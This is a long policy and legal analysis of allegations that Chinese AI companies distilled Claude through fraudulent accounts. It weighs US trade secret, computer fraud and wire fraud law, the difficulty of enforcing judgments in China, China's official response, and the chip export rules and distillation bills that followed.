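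Stealing trade secrets is also a crime under the Economic Espionage Act. The act has a separate offence for people who intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. That offence depends on what the distiller knew or intended, so the agencies' claim that Beijing was probably aware of the campaigns would not prove it. Prosecutors would also have to show that the models' answers were trade secrets, which Just Security calls a novel question.

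### Computer fraud and unauthorised access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has been given. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to see the information, even though he misused it. By the same reasoning, a customer with a valid account doesn't violate the CFAA by training a model on Claude's answers.

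The case against a distiller is stronger if it had no right to use the account. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a state website to extract protected records. That resembles using a stolen API key. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the methods Anthropic described included using illegally obtained keys.

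Returning after a ban is also risky. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the appeals court that covers California found a violation when a company kept collecting data after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its network address. A distiller that opens new accounts after Anthropic bans its old ones does something similar, though Anthropic would have to prove that the same company was behind both sets of accounts.

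An account opened under a false name before any ban is a harder case. The provider authorised the account, but only because someone lied. A court that called this hacking might have to say the same about a student in Shanghai who pretends to be in Singapore, and in *Van Buren* the Supreme Court worried about criminalising commonplace behaviour. Still, both Sokhansanj and Just Security think the CFAA fits these campaigns better than trade secret law does. Henderson and Lemley, writing before the 2026 disclosures, thought the CFAA offered providers only limited help.

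### Wire fraud

Wire fraud means using electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property through lies that matter to the victim. In February, Anthropic reported fraudulent accounts. If their operators gave false names or locations to get access that the company would otherwise have refused, those lies clearly mattered.

The Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that prosecutors in a fraud case don't have to show that the defendant meant to cause a financial loss. The case concerned a contractor that had won painting work by lying about its use of a disadvantaged supplier. The ruling weakened a defence that a distiller might raise, that Anthropic lost nothing because the distiller paid full price.

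Prosecutors must show that the defendant was after money or property. The contractor received money, whereas a distiller pays money and receives text. The Supreme Court has treated confidential business information as property since 1987, so a model's hidden reasoning might count, but it is less certain that an ordinary answer would. Prosecutors would have an easier case against someone who paid with a stolen credit card. In either case, they would have to show that people at the Chinese company knew about the lies, which is difficult if it was an account merchant who lied.

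### Has anyone sued or faced charges?

Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that providers had suspended some accounts but that none had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms. As far as is publicly known, no provider has yet sued any of the six companies over distillation, and no one has been criminally charged for it.

American technology companies are generally willing to sue. Beck Reed Riden reports that companies filed a record 1,552 federal trade secret cases in 2025. xAI and Apple have both sued OpenAI for allegedly obtaining secrets through their former employees. But Musk's courtroom admission about distilling OpenAI's technology doesn't appear to have led to a suit, even though xAI is an American company. The difficulty of suing companies in China therefore can't be the only reason for the lack of distillation cases.

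Losing a lawsuit can also be expensive. After a judge dismissed xAI's trade secret suit in June 2026, OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal fees. A provider that sued over distillation might also have to reveal how it detects campaigns, and if it lost, every customer could conclude that the ban on competing models is unenforceable.

Federal prosecutors have brought cases over AI hardware. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced charges against three people accused of diverting high-performance servers to China. Export control law covers those servers, so prosecutors did not need an untested theory about who owns a model's answers.

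### Enforcing the law against a company in China

If Anthropic won a judgment against Moonshot in California and Moonshot refused to pay, Anthropic would have to find assets in a country whose courts would help it collect. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's judgments. Chinese courts have enforced some American commercial judgments, but they can refuse on grounds of sovereignty or public interest, and the Chinese government has publicly sided with the companies. Alibaba would be easier to collect from, because it has business abroad and its shares trade in New York.

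Criminal charges face a similar obstacle, since China and the United States have no extradition treaty. Charges can still restrict where a person travels. Uren reports that a Chinese man accused of hacking was arrested on holiday in Milan, and that Italy extradited him to the United States in April 2026. An engineer charged over distillation would have the same reason to stay in China, but their employer could continue distilling.

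Sanctions and export controls instead bar American companies and banks from dealing with the target. A broken contract doesn't authorise the government to impose them. To restrict exports to a company, the Commerce Department needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company threatens national security or foreign policy interests. To impose broader financial sanctions, the president can declare an emergency over a foreign threat. Neither step requires proving a crime in court. One sanctions law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, does require theft of trade secrets, so using it would again raise the question of whether a model's answers are secrets.

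### The charge of a double standard

American providers trained their own models on other people's work, often without asking. Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (2026) reports that units of Sony Music and Warner Music sued Anthropic on 28 August 2026, 11 days before the advisory, over what they called one of the "most blatant ongoing thefts of intellectual property in history". Anthropic rejected the allegations and told Fortune (2026) that the suit recycled claims already before the courts. Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says* describes another suit against Anthropic, by the owners of 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley, who want nearly $50 million.

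In an earlier case over books, a judge ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on books was fair use, which copyright law allows, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, Fortune (2026) reports. A Chinese company could make the same distinction between training on material and how it was obtained, and argue that training on Claude's answers is lawful even if using fake accounts to get them was not.

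In response to the accusations, China's commerce ministry said that American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models, and it accused the United States of "double standards", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry named no companies, but Nvidia has disclosed doing this for its Nemotron models, and Thinking Machines for Inkling.

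The licence is the main difference between these cases and the ones in the advisory. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets anyone use it commercially, and said that this included distillation. Anthropic does not give its customers permission to distil Claude.

But publishing a model's parameters doesn't always give that permission. An earlier licence for Meta's open-weight Llama models, quoted in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), forbade using their output to improve other large language models. So each model's licence matters more than whether the model is open or closed.

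The difference in licences is a good answer to the ministry's comparison, but it doesn't answer the complaints of musicians and authors. If permission is what matters, the providers' position is weak, since many of the people whose work they used never gave it. The licence difference doesn't excuse xAI either, because OpenAI forbids using its closed models to build competitors.

Just Security also says the Chinese campaigns differ from scraping public websites because they used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. It adds that authors can sue American companies in American courts. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors is an example, and Anthropic would have little chance of collecting such a sum from Moonshot.

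Its main argument is that the government has a national security interest in keeping American AI capabilities away from China's military, however American companies got their own training data. That could justify treating a Chinese distiller more severely than an American one that broke the same terms. But the argument depends on distillation giving China's military something useful, which is a separate question from whether anyone stole Anthropic's property.

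## How did China respond, and what has the United States done since?

China's government responded to the advisory on 9 September 2026, the day after it came out. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). She urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations and smearing China", as translated in China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). She credited China's progress in AI to self-reliance and open cooperation, and said the two countries should work together more.

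The commerce ministry gave a longer answer the same day. Its spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, Xinhua reports, and described distillation as a neutral technique that model companies use worldwide. The spokesperson also accused Washington of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power and data. The spokesperson said China was willing to discuss AI with the United States, and that the two countries' leaders had already agreed to a dialogue between their governments, but that China would take "resolute countermeasures" if Washington suppressed Chinese AI companies "under the pretext of targeting distillation".

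The ministry has a point about the law, since no American statute specifically forbids distillation. But when it called distillation a common practice, it defended what the companies allegedly did without saying whether they did it.

In *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, Stan (2026) points out that Mao did not address any of the charges against particular companies, the account of how they routed requests, or the claim about shared subscriptions. Stan calls her response a diplomatic answer to a technical document. The agencies published little that a ministry could check, and a ministry may not have the companies' records. But neither ministry's reported remarks include the easiest rebuttal, that the dates in the charge against DeepSeek are impossible.

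State media were more combative. In the Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) wrote that the agencies had provided no evidence. They quoted Liu Wei, a laboratory director at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who thinks Washington tied the companies to China's government and military to justify more sanctions. In May, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had made a similar complaint in *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), which describes distillation as a widely accepted technique that American laboratories had begun to call theft.

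### What Washington has done

The American measures that have taken effect since September are about chips. Congress has bills aimed at distillation, but their sponsors introduced them before the advisory.

| | Measure | Last reported step | Officials' stated concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided | Licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | In force since 19 November | Chinese companies' remote use of American chips |
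| Decided | Seven companies added to the Entity List | Published on 25 November | Chips reaching unauthorised users |
| Proposed | Three chip bills, as part of the annual defence bill | Last key lawmaker agreed on 3 December | Sales of chips and chip-making tools to China |
| Proposed | Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | House committee approved it in April | Distillation |
| Proposed | BLADE Act | Senators introduced it in August | Distillation |
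| Proposed | Limits on Chinese open-weight models in sensitive work | Two House chairmen recommended them on 20 November | American reliance on Chinese models |
| Only reported | Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List | Administration was holding off in June | No public explanation |

### The Entity List

American exporters need a licence to supply controlled goods to foreign organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Before the advisory, an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. The firms included the memory-chip maker CXMT, so the panel can't have chosen all of them for distillation.

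Officials sounded tougher in July, when Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of possible sanctions. CTV News' *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts* reports that the Commerce Department was also investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese companies had obtained American chips illegally.

China Tech Bite reported in mid-October that the department had still not listed any of the six companies in response to the advisory. Z.AI had been on the list since January 2025 for other reasons.

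The department added seven companies to the Entity List in November, none of them among the six. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the department as citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Another, the Malaysian company Speedmatrix, reportedly ran Nvidia chips on Alibaba's behalf. So Alibaba faced a new restriction within three months of the advisory, though the government did not connect it with distillation.

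The department did not say that any of the seven had diverted chips. It could list a company over the risk alone, without proving anything in court. The administration's reported wish to avoid friction in June is therefore a better explanation than a lack of proof for why DeepSeek and Moonshot have not been listed.

A listing might not change much. Z.AI has been on the list for almost two years and has since released some of the strongest open-weight models. Listing a company restricts what Americans may export to it, but doesn't stop them from downloading its models or prevent a reseller from selling the company Claude's answers.

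In the spring, Just Security proposed escalating in phases, using the Entity List, a new sanctions order under the president's emergency powers, and a separate list of companies with ties to China's military. Americans may not buy shares in companies on the military list. That ban would matter a good deal to Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, but much less to Moonshot, which raises money privately.

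### Bills on distillation

The House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, passed the Foreign Affairs Committee in April by 43 votes to none, IAPS reports. Besides publicly naming distillers and allowing sanctions, it would let the government put them on the Entity List, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The Commerce Department can already list a company that threatens national security, so the main change would be political. Officials would find it harder to explain why they had not punished a company they had publicly named as an attacker.

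Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the BLADE Act with two colleagues on 5 August. Hagerty's office says in *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026) that the bill would deter foreign actors from stealing the proprietary capabilities of American AI companies.

The sponsors of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026) describe the problem as the extraction of "key technical features" from closed-source American models. That description would leave out Meta's Muse Glimmer and GPT-oss-20b, the open-weight OpenAI model that the agencies included in their list for Moonshot. A Chinese company could train on answers from either model without falling under the bills' stated purpose.

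The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, thinks the House bill is a good starting point because existing law probably can't deal with coordinated extraction on an industrial scale. But its *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) lists four shortcomings, the first of which is that the bill defines extraction too broadly by relying heavily on violations of the providers' terms of service. This objection is serious because providers write their own terms and can change them at any time, so Anthropic or OpenAI could in effect change what counts as an attack under federal law. Foreign academics who distil closed models for research might also meet the definition, although providers have mostly left them alone.

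### The annual defence bill

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach other bills to it. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to agree to attach three chip bills to the act, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

The AI Overwatch Act would bar the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and also covers remote access to chips in overseas data centres. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines.

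Scott also sponsors the BLADE Act, but Faisal does not mention distillation in describing the package. These three bills got further than the bills on distillation, and their progress did not depend on the advisory. Lawmakers had added the AI Overwatch Act to the defence bill in July, and by September Nvidia and its rival AMD were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). A year earlier, Nvidia had helped get a similar measure removed from the defence bill.

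### The chip rule of 19 November

Chinese companies had been able to use Nvidia's best chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. A Commerce Department rule to restrict this took effect on 19 November.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains how the rule works. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule applies worldwide. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent, are in China, so Alibaba can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo.

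Computing power becomes significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,840:

12,000,000 / 15,840 ≈ 758 chips

This agrees with a German report, KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), which puts the threshold at about 750 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s.

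DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. With 758 of them, the same training would still be possible but would take about five months instead of just under two. The limit would be a much more serious obstacle for a model like Kimi K3, which has about four times as many parameters as V3, especially since a developer also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers.

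A company could rent fewer chips at each of several data centres. The Commerce Department anticipated this by adding up the computing power of linked data centres, which share work over a network. Unlinked sites would still be useful for jobs that divide easily, such as answering customers' requests, but much less useful for training one large model, which requires the chips to exchange data constantly.

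The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for companies headquartered in the United States. For these countries, the department cited the risk that chips would be diverted to China. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The public can comment until 19 January, so the department may still change the details.

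Supporters of the rule did not present it as a response to distillation either. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the end of "dangerous export control loopholes" and did not mention distillation, although he co-sponsored the House bill against it.

But the two problems are related. Distillation frees a Chinese company's own chips for other work, as CNAS notes, so the new rule could make distillation more attractive.

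### Have Chinese companies slowed down?

The best evidence comes from a Reuters story of 26 November, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter said Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. One of them attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. According to Constantin, a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that such safeguards had also slowed that company's work, and that Google's and Meta's latest models were attractive substitutes.

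The sources are anonymous, and Z.AI, Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters. But people close to a Chinese company have little reason to invent this explanation, because safeguards against distillation can delay a model only if its developer was relying on distillation. If the sources are right, their account supports part of the advisory and contradicts the commerce ministry's claim that the accusations are groundless.

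This evidence doesn't show that distillation was the main cause of GLM-5.5's delay. The model has roughly three trillion parameters, about four times as many as the one behind Z.AI's other recent releases, and training a model that much larger can cause many problems. The chip rule took effect too late to explain much of the missed November date, but one source said it could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. That suggests Z.AI depends on foreign computing for training, even though it has advertised running a finished model on Chinese chips and has partly opened a data centre that uses them.

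Chinese companies have kept releasing models since the advisory. Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 on 23 November and says a new design lets the model, which has 750 billion parameters, match the performance of models with two to three trillion. If that is true, the design makes up for some of Z.AI's shortage of chips, though Constantin calls the model a stopgap.

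Moonshot is more exposed to the chip rule than Z.AI because it rents computing power abroad to train its models. KIberblick, citing The Information, says Nvidia chips in other countries were crucial to developing K3. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, and its insiders expect that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. In that case, Kimi K4 would come out around mid-2027.

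That forecast is for the worst case. Moonshot has stepped up its efforts to rent capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. European countries are not among the five that now need licences for advanced chips in general. But the limit on serving Chinese companies also applies in Europe, so Moonshot would have to stay under it, use a licensed data centre, or find an operator willing to break the rule.

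Data centre operators in Asia seem to expect less Chinese business. The Business Times reports that they have been approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. Rental prices also fall for other reasons, such as the arrival of newer chips, so the rule may explain only part of the drop.

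There is less evidence about distillation traffic. Anthropic reported a sharp fall in October, but nobody has published a total for all American providers. Google and Meta have not released figures that would show whether Moonshot's distillation moved to their models.

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes companies under pressure from both the American government and their American rivals. Chinese developers are also losing access to American chips, so if their models fall further behind in 2027, that will be poor evidence that they had depended on distillation.

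### American users of Chinese models

Nearly 200 American start-ups have urged the government not to cut them off from Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi, Qwen and GLM, arguing that losing them would make the start-ups less competitive, according to Chen and Li. They also cite figures from OpenRouter, an aggregator, where Chinese models had received more weekly use than American ones for 19 weeks in a row. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, since people who want Claude or GPT can buy directly from the provider. The last of those weeks ended two days before the advisory, so the figures can't show whether it discouraged anyone from using Chinese models.

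Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes the White House defending open-weight models in July while accusing Moonshot of theft, and suggests that this could let the government act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open models. However, sanctions on Moonshot could still reduce the supply of open models. Americans who had already downloaded Kimi could keep running it whatever happened to Moonshot, but full financial sanctions would generally stop them from paying for its online service, and with less revenue the company might publish fewer models.

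Two Republican committee chairmen in the House would go further than the White House. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes their 20 November report, which cites Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples of companies using Chinese models. The chairmen call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

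This is a recommendation, so nobody has to follow it yet. If it became law, it would affect Chinese models regardless of how their developers had trained them, so a Chinese company that had never sent Claude a request would lose the same customers as Moonshot.

CNAS raises another difficulty with punishing only the distillers. Once a Chinese developer has trained its model on answers extracted from an American one, others can distil from the Chinese model. A company could therefore benefit from Claude's answers without using a fraudulent account, and perhaps without knowing it. This also applies to American developers that train on Kimi's output.

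### Allies and the talks with China

The agencies asked allied countries to respond, but the measures adopted since then have mainly left foreign governments and companies with new American rules to deal with. Malaysia, where three of the seven newly listed companies are based, planned to warn its data centres about blacklisted firms, The Business Times reports. The MATCH Act would give allied countries 150 days to bring their export controls into line with American ones. The bill would affect Tokyo Electron in Japan and especially the Dutch company ASML, which expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. Negotiators softened the bill so that ASML could still service restricted machines in China with American permission.

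According to Chen and Li, the Financial Times reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its latest model before release. Some British officials feared that American companies were going along with their government's protectionism. The story came out a day after the advisory, so the advisory is unlikely to have caused Anthropic's decision. Global Times has an obvious interest in disagreements between the United States and its allies, but losing such tests would also matter outside China, because the institute has found weaknesses in both American and Chinese models.

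In July, analysts told Reuters that threats to sanction Chinese developers could derail efforts to set up a US-China dialogue on AI safety, just as more powerful models were raising fears of serious security breaches (Aaj News, *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts*, 2026). Trump and Xi still met about two weeks after the advisory, while Senate Democrats held a news conference to press Trump over his dealings with Xi (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026).

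The American government has also not yet done exactly what China's commerce ministry warned against. The ministry promised countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies, but Washington has cited chips to justify its new restrictions. Beijing may well see this as the same policy with a different justification, since the ministry also accused the United States in that statement of seeking a monopoly on computing power. Still, the difference gives both governments some room to keep talking. They would lose it if the Commerce Department listed DeepSeek or Moonshot for distillation, which may be one reason it has not done so.
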